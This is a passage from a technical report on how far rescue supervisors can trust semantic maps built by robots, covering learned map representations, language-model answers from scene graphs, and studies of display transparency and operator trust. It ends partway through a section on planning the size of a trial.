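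Relations between objects are harder to calibrate, because a picture may contain little evidence for them. *FunFact* (2026), for example, estimates which switch controls which lamp. Its confidence matched reality better than a competing system's in ambiguous cases, partly because it can take into account that different switches probably control different lamps. The comparison used only four confidence groups, each 25 percentage points wide, so it could not show whether a value of 95% was more reliable than one of 80%. Canh and colleagues point out that semantic maps have few standard quality tests, which makes such systems hard to rank.

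A display can also replace the percentage with a short list of possible labels. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the length of the list from past errors. The developers map several environments whose true labels they know and record the worst error in each, over all cells and all possible robot paths. With 19 environments and a target of 90%, they would take the 18th-smallest error as the limit. If that limit were 0.7, the list would include every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A shape with probabilities of 0.55 for "person", 0.35 for "coat" and 0.10 for "chair" would appear as "person or coat".

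A supervisor can act more easily on "person or coat" than on "person, 55%", because she knows what to look for in the picture. The lists of possible labels can become long, since the method allows for the worst error anywhere in an environment. The 90% guarantee holds only if the new site is similar to the ones used to set the limit, so tests in intact offices would not support it in a collapsed building.

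## Deciding when an opaque learned map is acceptable

A program can attach a percentage or a list of possible labels only to something the map stores as a separate entry, such as a cell or a marker. Many newer maps instead store much of the scene as numbers learned by a neural network. The result is often sharper or more accurate than an older map, but the supervisor cannot find out what a given part of it is based on. She can still use such a map for some decisions, depending on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could catch it in time.

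### How learned maps store a scene

A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores a scene in the weights of a network. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a picture, the program follows a ray through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, with dense points counting for more. Training adjusts the weights until the drawn pictures match the robot's photographs. A person can inspect the pictures and the estimated distances, but no single weight belongs to a particular wall, so nobody can look up which photograph produced the wall in the map.

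A Gaussian splat map stores the scene as a list of soft, coloured blobs. According to *Laplace-Beltrami Operator for Gaussian Splatting* (2025), each blob has a centre, a shape and orientation, an opacity and a colour function. A person can select a blob, measure its position or delete it, but there are a great many of them. *Gaussian Splatting as a Unified Representation for Autonomy in Unstructured Environments* (2025) lists outdoor maps with 800 to 1,150 blobs per square metre. The software in *SplatCtrl* (2026) also adds random noise after each training step and moves unused blobs elsewhere, so a blob's place in the list has no lasting meaning.

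Feature-vector maps use a network such as CLIP to attach a list of numbers, or vector, to each point. They allow the open-vocabulary search described earlier, but the supervisor cannot interpret the numbers directly.

Direct-geometry networks, such as VGGT, take a batch of ordinary images and output camera positions, distances and 3D points in one pass. A person can inspect the points, and often a confidence value for each, but can't trace why the network put a wall eight metres away rather than ten, whereas older software lets an engineer list the image matches used to compute a point.

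### What they gain over older methods

*F²SLAM* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest direct-geometry results, from a system that feeds a network's predictions into a conventional back end. The table gives the average error in the robot's estimated path. "Uncalibrated" means the software did not know the camera's optical properties beforehand. DROID-SLAM is a learned system from 2021.

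| Benchmark | F²SLAM, uncalibrated | DROID-SLAM, calibrated | Best in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUM RGB-D, indoors | 2.7 cm | 3.8 cm | F²SLAM, 2.7 cm |
| 7-Scenes, indoors | 5.2 cm | 5.0 cm | SLAM-Former, 4.1 cm |
| Replica, synthetic rooms | 0.2 cm | 0.3 cm | F²SLAM, 0.2 cm |
| KITTI, long drives outdoors | 30.8 m | 100.3 m | LDSO, 22.4 m |

Learned mapping systems are quickly becoming more accurate. In January, *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026) reported an error of 4.1 centimetres on the TUM recordings, about 23% below its predecessor, and F²SLAM cut this to 2.7 centimetres by October. DROID-SLAM's error on the same recordings was 16.3 centimetres without calibration. Accuracy without calibration could matter for a robot whose camera has been knocked or replaced. On long drives, however, LDSO, a hand-designed system from 2018, still did better than F²SLAM because it closes loops and F²SLAM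 does not.

These errors leave out mistakes in scale, which a rescuer would care about. The evaluation software shifts, rotates and rescales each estimated path to fit the true one before measuring the error. A map that showed a 30-metre corridor as 27 metres long, and shrank everything else in proportion, would score as well in the table as the same map at the correct scale. A buyer should ask for the error in scale separately.

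Radiance fields mainly improve the picture. *Radiance Fields for Robotic Teleoperation* (Wilder-Smith, Patil and Hutter, 2024) compared them with a mesh built from distance measurements. The NeRF clearly showed a glass bowl that the mesh missed entirely. Drawing one large image took the NeRF about a second and the splat map less than a hundredth of a second. *Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* (Page, Susbielle and colleagues, 2025) then presented a splat system that reached a usable picture in five seconds, compared with 35 for the 2024 system, and redrew the operator's view 30 times a second instead of once.

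### A clear picture can hide an error

Training rewards a radiance field for matching photographs, which it can do without having the right shape. The *Laplace-Beltrami* paper notes that blobs may float in free space or sit inside objects if this improves the rendered image.

Suppose the robot photographs the end wall of the corridor from two side-by-side spots 10 centimetres apart. Its camera is 672 pixels wide and has a 90-degree field of view, so a point at distance d metres shifts by 33.6/d pixels between the two images. The shift is 3.36 pixels if the wall is 10 metres away and 2.80 pixels if it is 12 metres away. A two-metre error therefore changes the match by only about half a pixel, and the picture looks equally sharp with the wall at either distance. On a blank wall, the software may not find any points to match.

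The usual scores don't reveal this kind of error, because they measure how closely a drawn image matches a photograph. *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (2026) notes that such scores indicate little about geometry, and found no widely adopted benchmark for the geometric quality that robots need. Page and colleagues measured image quality only from viewpoints the robot had already used, but an operator can move the virtual camera anywhere. In the display by Wilder-Smith and colleagues, she can even cut away a wall and look in from a side the robot never saw.

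Moving objects cause a different error. *SplatCtrl* reports that a fast-moving robot can leave a trail of blobs where it used to be, and that stray blobs can trigger false collision warnings. A supervisor might mistake the trail on screen for rubble, or for a casualty who has since crawled away.

Some systems add information that would help the operator. *GeomGS* (2025) gives each point a score for how reliable its geometry is, which a display could show as a tint. *Splatblox* (2025) combines a splat map with distances measured by lidar. For rescue work, a display should also mark any view from a direction the robot never saw, because the picture is largely a guess.

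### What operators did with them

Wilder-Smith and colleagues showed 20 people with robotics experience a recorded scan of a switchboard cabinet. They rated a mesh and a NeRF, each viewed on a screen and in a virtual reality headset. Participants preferred the NeRF for perceiving the scene and identifying objects, but the mesh for moving the robot, because it showed more clearly where the robot was relative to its surroundings. They rated only one scene and did not have to complete a task.

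Page and colleagues measured performance, though with only five people, none of whom had flown a drone before. Each explored an unknown arena for a minute, then had to drop a marker on one of three identical targets, identified by a clue such as "the target next to the red chair". With an older type of 3D map, two of the five failed to pick out the target because the picture was too poor. The splat map gave the fastest times and the most precise drops.

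The paper lists the camera feed condition first and the splat map condition last. If all participants followed that order, practice could explain part of the improvement. The two studies support using picture-like maps to recognise things, but neither tested whether people notice when the map is wrong.

### What a smaller map can no longer answer

Suppose the map of the supervisor's building has a million points, each with a vector of 512 numbers that take two bytes each:

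1,000,000 × 512 × 2 bytes = 1.024 gigabytes

If the software replaces each vector with a one-byte label, the labels take up one megabyte. Over a ten-megabit-per-second radio link, the vectors would take almost 14 minutes to send, and the labels would take less than a second.

One byte can distinguish 256 categories, which is plenty for a fixed list of hazards. An operator can use the smaller map to find every point labelled "gas cylinder", but not to find a child's red rucksack if "rucksack" was not on the list. The map also can't show that a point labelled "bottle" looked almost as much like a gas cylinder. If the team later improves its list of categories, it can't relabel the map unless someone kept the images.

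Storing one vector per object instead of one per point takes much less storage. For 300 objects, the vectors take about 0.3 megabytes, and the five cropped pictures of each object recommended earlier add about 30 megabytes. The supervisor can still search for the rucksack and check the result by eye. The search would miss anything the software never outlined as an object, such as a crack across a ceiling.

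### Whether trust requires transparency

Colelough's claim that trust in a map requires some symbolic reasoning fits the supervisor fairly well, because Colelough has in mind an operator who is not immersed in the situation and needs the map to summarise it. But the rescuer walking down the corridor needs to know whether the floor is there, which no named category can establish. A lidar occupancy map has no symbols for floors or walls, yet a program can list the five sweeps that crossed the floor. A rule that corridors have floors would be symbolic and easy to read, but dangerous in a collapsed building. For the floor, the link to measurements protects the rescuer, though symbols are more useful for the "person" marker.

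Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should prefer interpretable models to opaque ones with explanations added afterwards, because a separate explanation can be wrong about what the model did. Her advice is easy to follow when mapping the floor, because a lidar grid is a good alternative and works in the dark. It is harder to follow for the marker that shows a person, because hand-written rules are much worse than networks at recognising people in pictures. A team that refused to use an opaque detector would have to watch all the video itself. Even so, her argument suggests that the screen should show the photograph beside the marker, rather than a second program's explanation of why the network produced the label "person".

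In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that trust does not require transparency. He writes mainly about military systems and compares the person in charge of an opaque machine to a dog handler. People trust dogs, and each other, without seeing how they reach decisions. In his account, this trust comes from training, testing and familiarity, and people can also come to trust a machine that works as intended under many test conditions. He adds that a wrong explanation may damage trust more than no explanation.

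Relying on an opaque map is in some ways like relying on a search dog, whose alerts rescue teams already act on. But a map presents thousands of pieces of information at once, while a dog's alert gives only one. A handler may also work with the same dog for years, whereas a supervisor may use the robot only a few times a year, and a software update can change the network overnight.

Testing also takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly shows open floor in fewer than 1% of corridors, a team needs about 300 test corridors with no failures, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test corridors must also resemble the next site. A power station that sends the same robot past the same pipes every week could collect that evidence. A rescue team probably could not, and one of the mine rescuers quoted earlier would not accept even a 1% failure rate.

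Wood grants that opacity makes an operation harder to oversee and to assess afterwards. The rescuer also cannot tell from 300 successes whether today's corridor is the exception, though another measurement can show this if there is time to take one. Wood's argument therefore works best for choosing which system to buy, while deciding whether to send someone down a particular corridor requires evidence about that corridor.

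He also argues that a weapon that strikes less often may deserve more trust if it holds back to protect civilians. Similarly, a map that leaves uncertain areas of floor grey looks less complete than one that fills them in, but it is safer to follow on foot.

### Putting a readable check on a learned part

A common compromise is to use a neural network for perception and add a human-readable layer on top. SymboSLAM adds a layer of rules, but its area maps still scored only 7.4 out of 100 in the field. Rules help a commander find a wrong label, but only if someone checks the map.

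Geometry allows a stricter check. F²SLAM compares each of the network's predictions with the current estimate of the scene and accepts it only if enough of the image agrees. When Xu and colleagues turned this check off on the Replica rooms, the path error rose from 0.23 to 58 centimetres. The system also limits the weight of accepted predictions, which averages about 20% indoors. At that weight, a prediction that differs from the other measurement by three pixels moves the result by about 0.6 pixels. An engineer who doesn't understand the network can therefore still calculate roughly how far it can shift a measurement.

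But the tracker behind the current estimate is also a neural network that uses the same camera images, so a mirror could fool both. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check can reject bad predictions but not correct them, and that the network performs poorly on moving objects and surfaces with little texture. Lidar would be a more independent check in a dark or featureless corridor. The maker should also log every prediction for investigators, because each newly accepted one replaces the last.

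### Explanations added afterwards

An early system for disaster maps shows how an added explanation can go wrong. *Explainable Semantic Mapping for First Responders* (Oh, Hebert and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that turns aerial images into a cost map, which gives each spot a number for how hard or dangerous it is to cross. The network learns these numbers through inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from example routes what the people who chose them were avoiding. A planner then finds the route with the lowest total.

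In one example, a user asks for a safe route to take a patient to the nearest hospital. The system chooses a longer road and explains that the shortest one passes through a flooded area. A separate network had learned the label "flooded area" from a few examples, which is useful after a disaster, when there is no time to label thousands of images.

The cost map can use any visual feature the network has learned to use, while the explanation uses only the known labels. The network might have avoided the road because of its colour or the shadows across it, and the explanation would still mention the flood because "flooded area" is the nearest available label. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) notes that explanations of this kind need not reflect the reasoning behind a decision. It also cites research finding that the explanations people rate as good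 are not always the ones that help them.

A program can test the explanation by editing the image so that the flooded stretch looks like dry road, then planning again. If the planner now takes the short route, the flood was probably the reason. If it still takes the long one, the explanation is at best incomplete. Oh and colleagues report neither such a test nor a trial with first responders. The explanation is still useful to a driver, because someone can check whether the road is under water.

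### When a language model answers for the map

A language model that answers questions from a scene graph can give a wrong answer because it misreads the graph or because the graph itself is wrong. An answer is faithful if it matches the graph, but it is true only if the graph also matches the building.

Ray and colleagues came closest to measuring faithfulness, because they compared answers with the stored graph. On a graph of one floor of a university building, with 65 objects, the best 2025 model answered 94% of 100 questions correctly, compared with 83% on the large outdoor graph described earlier. Qwen3-32B, an open model that ran on a single workstation and so could be used at a disaster site without an internet connection, scored 74% on the indoor graph and 67% on the outdoor one. The smallest model tested scored only 8% and 7%, so a maker that switches to a smaller model to save power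 has to repeat the test.

Models are less reliable when the graph does not contain the answer. *KG-Guard* (2026) tested this with general knowledge graphs, not maps. When the retrieved part of the graph lacked the answer, the models declined to answer only 35% to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset. Otherwise, they gave an answer that the retrieved facts could not support. The equivalent for a map would be a confident reply about a room that no robot has entered.

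A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the map either. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (2026) warns that a lucky guess can conceal missing evidence. If the supervisor asks where the fire extinguisher is, "in the corridor" would be a good guess in almost any building. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (2026) tested for this by swapping the graph a model received. When the model also had its memory as text, the swap made almost no difference to its performance, which suggests that it was hardly using the graph. A buyer can run a similar test by loading another building's graph; if the answers stay the same, they do not come from the map.

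The graphs in that study also missed half of the visible object types and got only 45.5% of the pairings between object type and room right. A model that read them perfectly would still give many false answers about what is where. An operator therefore can't use a faithfulness percentage to decide whether to send a rescuer.

Some of these failures are easy to fix. The database distinguishes an empty result from an unmapped room, so ordinary software should write the replies for those two cases, rather than leaving them to the language model. The log should keep every query, because the model may run several before it answers.

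### Choosing for a particular decision

An opaque map may add a warning without an explanation, because a false warning usually causes only a detour. It should not remove a warning, or change floor from grey (unknown) to white (free), without a measurement that someone can check. This matters most when operators have no time for a second look, which is also when they are most tempted to trust a clear picture.

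If an investigation may follow, the system may need to save the pictures it displays as well as a log of map versions. A radiance field that is still training changes from minute to minute, so the view from 14:07 may be impossible to reproduce at 14:20.

The table applies these rules to typical decisions. The published studies do not settle where the boundaries lie, so each team should adjust them to its own work.

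| Decision | Stakes | Time available | Chance to verify | Later investigation | Use of an opaque map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to send the robot next | Low: a wasted trip | Minutes | Good: the robot will see for itself | Unlikely | Acceptable alone |
| What an object is | Medium | Minutes | Good if the system kept the photographs | Possible | Acceptable with the photographs beside it |
| Routine inspection of a familiar plant | Medium | Hours | Good: plans, earlier maps and repeat visits | Possible | Acceptable after enough tests at that plant, with images saved |
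| Whether to send a rescuer when the robot can scan again | High | Ten minutes or more | Good | Likely | Use it to suggest a route, then confirm the floor with lidar |
| Whether to send a rescuer at once | High | Two minutes | Poor | Likely | Use it only for extra warnings; rely on measured floor, and treat the rest as unexplored |
| Whether to declare an area clear | High: a missed person may die | Varies | Poor once the team has left | Very likely | Not acceptable alone; require a record of what the sensors covered and a check by a person |

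## Testing whether the explanations help

Several of these rules depend on someone noticing that the map is wrong. An explanation should make this more likely, but it can also make a wrong map more convincing. To distinguish these effects, a trial must measure how well operators decide as well as how they feel about the display.

### What to measure

The usual way to measure situation awareness is to pause the task without warning, blank the screen and ask the operator about the situation. Verhagen's Delft doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), used this method in simulated rescues, asking among other things which areas the robot had searched and which victims it had found there. For the supervisor's map, a tester could ask which rooms no robot has entered (perception), which "person" marker depends on a single sighting (comprehension) and which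 route will still be open when the rescuer comes back (projection).

Since a supervisor can read a wrong map correctly, the tester should score each answer twice, once against the map and once against the building. A display can improve the first score without improving the second.

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. A low score doesn't always mean the explanations helped, because someone who accepts every label without checking it will also find the task easy.

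Task performance covers results such as casualties found, rooms searched in vain and time taken to decide. Measuring situation awareness is not a substitute for measuring task performance, because *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two.

Trust is the easiest of these to measure badly. A questionnaire shows how much people trust a system, while calibrated trust depends on whether they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. To measure that, the tester needs a map with some labels known to be right and others known to be wrong, and counts how many of each the operator accepts. A standard measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") combines the two shares:

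d′ = z(share of right labels accepted) − z(share of wrong labels accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell right labels from wrong ones. Suppose a test map has 30 right labels and 10 wrong ones, and the maker tries two ways of explaining them.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions | d′ |
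|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 27 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 31 of 40 | 1.03 |
| Labels with a persuasive sentence | 29 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 31 of 40 | 0.99 |
| Labels with the pictures behind them | 27 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 35 of 40 | 2.12 |

With the persuasive sentence, people accept 37 labels instead of 33 and would probably report more trust, but they make no more correct decisions. With the pictures, they accept fewer labels and make better decisions. A trial report should give both shares as well as d′, because missed casualties and false alarms need separate limits.

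### A trial on a mock disaster site

Ruan and colleagues tested their indicators, which score features of the robot's surroundings, with people supervising a real robot. They recruited 16 university staff and students, eight women and eight men. Each participant carried out two five-minute missions in an outdoor arena, one with three indicators on the screen and one without. The indicators covered radiation, laser noise and signs of human activity.

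The robot drove itself along a planned route, and the participant could take over at any time. One victim was near the route, with personal belongings in view of the camera, and another was away from the route, hidden behind obstacles. Participants also had to judge whether pairs of 3D shapes were identical or mirror images, to simulate the other demands on an operator's attention. The researchers varied the order of the two missions and changed the victims' positions between them.

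The researchers excluded two people from the analysis. One had not followed the instructions, so that person's data were incomplete. The other never used the robot's autonomous mode and said she had "zero trust in any robot system". For the remaining 14, the researchers compared the two missions on 12 measures.

| Measure | p-value | Result with the indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.007 | Lower |
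| Trust in one's own awareness | 0.031 | Higher |
| Time to switch driving mode after a change | 0.040 | Shorter |
| Trust in the system | 0.080 | No significant difference |
| Victims found | 0.102 | No significant difference |
| Share of time driving by hand | 0.173 | No significant difference |
| Speed on the shapes task | 0.194 | No significant difference |
| Number of switches between driving modes | 0.241 | No significant difference |
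| Reaching the end point in time | 0.317 | No significant difference |
| Accuracy on the shapes task | 0.514 | No significant difference |
| Loss of accuracy compared with a test beforehand | 0.515 | No significant difference |
| Number of shape pairs completed | 0.542 | No significant difference |

With 12 tests, some results can fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. None of the results passes this threshold, and none passes the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction either. Ruan and colleagues applied no correction because they considered the study exploratory, which is reasonable as long as readers treat the results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

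The results still justify a larger trial. If the indicators had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, three or more p-values would fall below 0.05 only about 2% of the time. The 2% is only a rough guide because the tests overlap, since "trust in the system" is one question from the questionnaire on trust in one's awareness.

The evidence that the indicators helped participants find more victims is weaker than it appears from the p-value. The published statistics are consistent with only three of the 14 participants finding a different number of victims in the two missions, all three finding more with the indicators. An exact test on those three would give a p-value of 0.25. With only two victims to find, most participants had little room to improve.

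The faster reactions may have come from a warning sound rather than the scores. The system played the sound whenever an indicator's score rose, and the researchers had advised participants to take over the driving when the situation changed, so the sound alone might have worked just as well. The sound may also have made the benefit look smaller than it was, because it lasted three seconds and some participants waited for it to end before they switched.

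Participants' higher trust in their own awareness does not show that they were more aware, because the researchers relied on a questionnaire adapted from research on automated driving and did not pause the missions to ask what participants knew. They also included no deliberately wrong scores, so the study cannot show whether the extra trust was justified. Removing the woman with no trust in robots makes the trust results harder to apply to a fire service, which may well employ people like her.

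Ruan and colleagues also looked for correlations between the measures, but most of those they discuss are between 0.37 and 0.43, below the roughly 0.54 needed for significance at the 5% level in a sample of 14. The paper is inconsistent, too, about who drove by hand. According to the abstract, the indicators encouraged people with higher trust in the system to drive by hand more, but the discussion reports that people with low trust strongly favoured it.

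For a buyer, the main limitation is that the indicators were scores shown beside the map. Both missions used the same kind of lidar map, and its entries had no labels. The trial therefore gives some evidence that a summary of the surroundings makes the job feel easier, but it did not test whether operators judge a map better when they can see the reasons for its labels.

### What more transparency does for awareness

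Most other trials have tested advice from an automated system, such as which vehicle to send or how to steer a ship. They are still useful for maps because an operator can also accept or reject a map's labels. In these trials, "transparency" usually means showing the operator more of the system's reasoning, expected outcomes or uncertainty.

Some of the better evidence comes from ship navigation, because the participants were professionals. Koen van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, began with a review of 17 experiments from safety-critical work. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload, although results varied with the task and the kind of system. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues then asked 34 navigators to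 interpret a collision-avoidance system at four levels of transparency in 16 traffic situations.

The navigators' awareness improved as the display showed more, and their workload did not change. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and planned. The paper advises caution in time-critical uses, which would include the supervisor's two-minute decision. A second maritime study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), found that added layers of information did not improve awareness at every level. It also found a tendency toward passive decisions.

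A US Army study, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), shows how easily awareness questions can mislead. In the study, 45 students monitored a simulated ground robot, with 15 students using each of three displays. The first display showed only the robot's current status, such as its battery level. The second added zones that could help or endanger the robot, and the third added predictions and uncertainty to those.

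Average scores on the questions that every group could answer were almost the same, at 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. The groups differed significantly in a combined test of four questions (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly after correction. Trust rose over the session only with the second display. The change in trust differed significantly across the groups (p = 0.045), but again no two groups differed significantly. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

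Other questions exaggerated the benefit because the first group's display did not contain the answers. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, for example, the first group scored 31% and the others 86% and 79%. Boyce and colleagues removed such questions from the comparison of all three groups. A map trial would have the same problem if it asked how many sightings support a marker when only one version displays the number. That question would test whether people can read that version, whereas "Is there a person in the storeroom?" is fair to everyone.

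### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

An operator can follow good advice more often just by agreeing with everything. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) measured both how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. In the experiment, 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles. A program recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the screen also showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered.

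With this extra information, participants accepted right advice more often, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. They did not reject wrong advice more often. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree. They could have seen the errors on the screen, because a condition the program had overlooked was missing from its graph. A map that shows its evidence could have the same problem, because a supervisor may be reassured by having the pictures and not examine them.

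About half the participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. Seeing this had no overall benefit. When confidence was lower, participants rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and they took longer. The confidence information mainly changed how often they agreed with the program, not how well they could tell right advice from wrong advice.

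Confidence values may help more when high-confidence advice is much more accurate than low-confidence advice. The paper contrasts its result with an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, where high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice 25%. Pilots who saw these values were less likely to follow wrong advice, although some rejected all low-confidence advice. A maker who wants to print percentages on a map should therefore first check how much accuracy differs between labels marked 60% and those marked 90%.

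A specific reason for doubt may be more useful than a general level of confidence. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues with a similar choice between plans. When the program showed its reasons, people rejected 67% of its wrong recommendations, an increase of 12 percentage points. When it also showed specific doubts, for example about how fog would affect speed, they rejected 81%. The equivalent on a map would be a note such as "seen once, through dust" instead of "62%", though nobody appears to have compared the two.

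Reviews of the research differ on the average benefit of transparency. The 2024 paper cites *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) among reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without increasing time or workload. But Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Accurate use of automation and overall task performance are different measures, which may explain part of the difference. A maker who cites "research showing that transparency works" should therefore have to specify which measure the research used.

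### When more explanation does not help

Extra information can undo the benefit of an explanation. Bhaskara also reviews an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which a program suggested changes to a convoy's route. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the program gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also said how old that information was, the improvement disappeared, apparently because people were unsure how to interpret the age.

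That result matters for maps because the supervisor often needs to know how old a marker is. A trial should test how the age is worded, since a time shown alone may confuse people.

Bhaskara describes other cases where more information led to worse results. In one, predictions improved people's understanding of a robot and their ability to anticipate it, but the benefit was no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty. In a route-planning task, people who saw both predictions and reasons used more fuel than those who saw only reasons. They also spent longer at each checkpoint than people who had only basic information.

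Changing how a robot explains itself sometimes improves only users' ratings. In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, a master's thesis at Delft, Kap (2022) had 46 people lead a simulated search-and-rescue team. Some received explanations from the robot in a style suited to a team leader, while the others received explanations in randomly chosen styles. The suited explanations scored higher for trust, satisfaction and ease of understanding, but did not significantly improve awareness or team performance. Both groups received explanations, so the study does not show what would happen without any.

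Verhagen found the opposite pattern, a change in behaviour without a change in trust. In a simulated rescue, a robot assigned each morally sensitive decision to itself or to the human, who could overrule the assignment. Some participants saw no additional explanation, some saw which features of the situation had influenced the robot, and some saw the possible consequences. The explanations made no significant difference to trust, but people who saw the consequences took decisions back from the robot more often.

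Even so, participants overlooked a lot. Each worked with two robots, one that left about 71% of the decisions to people and one that left only 19%. Just 53% of participants noticed the difference. Participants intervened with the more independent robot in only 27% of the cases where the researchers thought they should have. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that operators will notice a change in how a map behaves, such as a new filter that removes moving people.

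The thesis also presents TEAMS, a firefighting robot system that proposes and explains its next destinations, then drives to them by itself. It is meant for places where smoke makes it hard to steer by camera. Verhagen concludes that users need more training and that the design and software need further refinement.

Explanations may also cause people to check less. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that transparency did not make decisions more accurate and that operators verified the automation's advice less often. This is a reason for a map trial to log every time a participant opens the picture behind a label.

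Time pressure remains a problem even with a good display. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice. Transparency made their decisions more accurate overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Telling people to be careful may not help either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system warned participants to take their time and check the display when their trust did not match its reliability, but their accuracy did not improve.

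The benefit also depends on the user and the system. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that extra information helped only people who were better at controlling their attention. In nuclear plant simulators, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reported benefits in two experiments with automation of individual plant components. A third experiment, in which automation carried out whole procedures, did not reproduce them. Tests with a map drawn by one closely supervised robot may therefore be a poor guide to how people will use a map from a team of robots that plans its own search.

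### Earlier trials of map displays

Most trials of the maps themselves were run before neural networks supplied the labels, and they compared layouts. In 2007, Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks tested displays that combined the map, the video and the robot's position in one 3D view. People generally drove robots better with this view than with separate side-by-side panels.

The same year, Drury, Keyes and Yanco had eight search-and-rescue specialists use a map-centred display and a video-centred one, and analysed what the specialists said as they worked. The specialists were more aware of the robot's location and state with the map display, and more aware of its surroundings and activities with the video display. These studies support keeping the map and the pictures together, but they cannot show whether people catch a wrong label.

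### Designing a test for a map

A trial that answers this question needs at least three versions of the same map.

| Version | What the participant sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | Walls, floor, unvisited space and numbered spots with no names | How well people do without labels |
| Labels | The same map, with a label and a confidence value at each spot | Whether labels help, and how often people accept wrong ones |
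| Labels with evidence | The same labels, plus the pictures, the number of separate sightings and the time of the last one | Whether the evidence helps people tell right labels from wrong |

All three versions should include the robot's recorded video, because a real supervisor would have it. The evidence version then tests whether having the relevant picture one click away helps. Any warning sounds, training and time limits should also be the same, so that a difference between versions has only one likely cause.

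The simplest test uses three recorded missions in similar buildings. Each participant uses a different version for each mission, and the tester varies the order of the versions and the building paired with each. Recordings ensure that everyone sees the same errors. They also remove the work of supervising a live robot, so the tester should add a second task, as Ruan and colleagues did with the shapes. A smaller live exercise can follow once the recorded trial has shown which version is better.

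The best source of wrong labels for the test is the detector's own mistakes in earlier recordings. Swapping labels at random creates errors that are too easy to catch, such as a picture of a chair marked "person". The mission should include a coat labelled "person" with high confidence, a label in the wrong room and a marker left behind after a casualty has moved. It should also include correct labels with poor pictures, such as a real casualty mostly covered by dust, to find out whether the pictures lead participants to reject them. One casualty with no marker would test whether participants pay attention to unsearched space.

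The proportion of wrong labels affects the result. With 10 wrong labels out of 40, the map is as reliable as the program in the 2024 experiment, and participants soon learn to be suspicious. If the real product is right 95% of the time, only two labels out of 40 should be wrong, but then each participant reveals very little about how people handle errors. A practical compromise is to run the main comparison with 10 wrong labels, and a longer follow-up at the product's real error rate.

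For each numbered spot, participants decide whether to send a rescuer there for a casualty. This question works for all three versions, including the one without labels, and the tester can check each answer against what was in the building. Participants have 15 minutes for 40 spots, or about 22 seconds each, so any time they spend reading explanations leaves less for other spots and affects their results.

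The tester should pause the task twice in each mission to ask awareness questions that participants can answer with any of the three versions. Participants fill in the workload and trust questionnaires after each mission. The log records which pictures they opened and how long they took to make each decision.

The tester should choose the main measure before the trial begins, to avoid having 12 results and no way to decide which to believe. A sensible choice is the difference in d′ between labels alone and labels with evidence, calculated from the spots labelled "person". Someone who accepts all ten wrong labels, or none, would have an infinite d′. The 2024 experiment avoided this by replacing a share of 0 with 0.5/n and a share of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of labels of that kind.

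Before the trial, the tester should also decide which participants to exclude and how much harm would count as failure. For example, the evidence version could fail if participants reject more real casualties with it than without it, even if they also catch more coats mistaken for casualties.

### How many participants it takes

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. When each person uses both versions, researchers express this difference as a paired effect, which is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvement across people. If the evidence raises d′ by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the effect is 0.5, which is medium by convention.

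Testers usually want an 80% chance, or "power", of detecting the effect if it is real, at a significance threshold of 0.05. The approximate number of people is:

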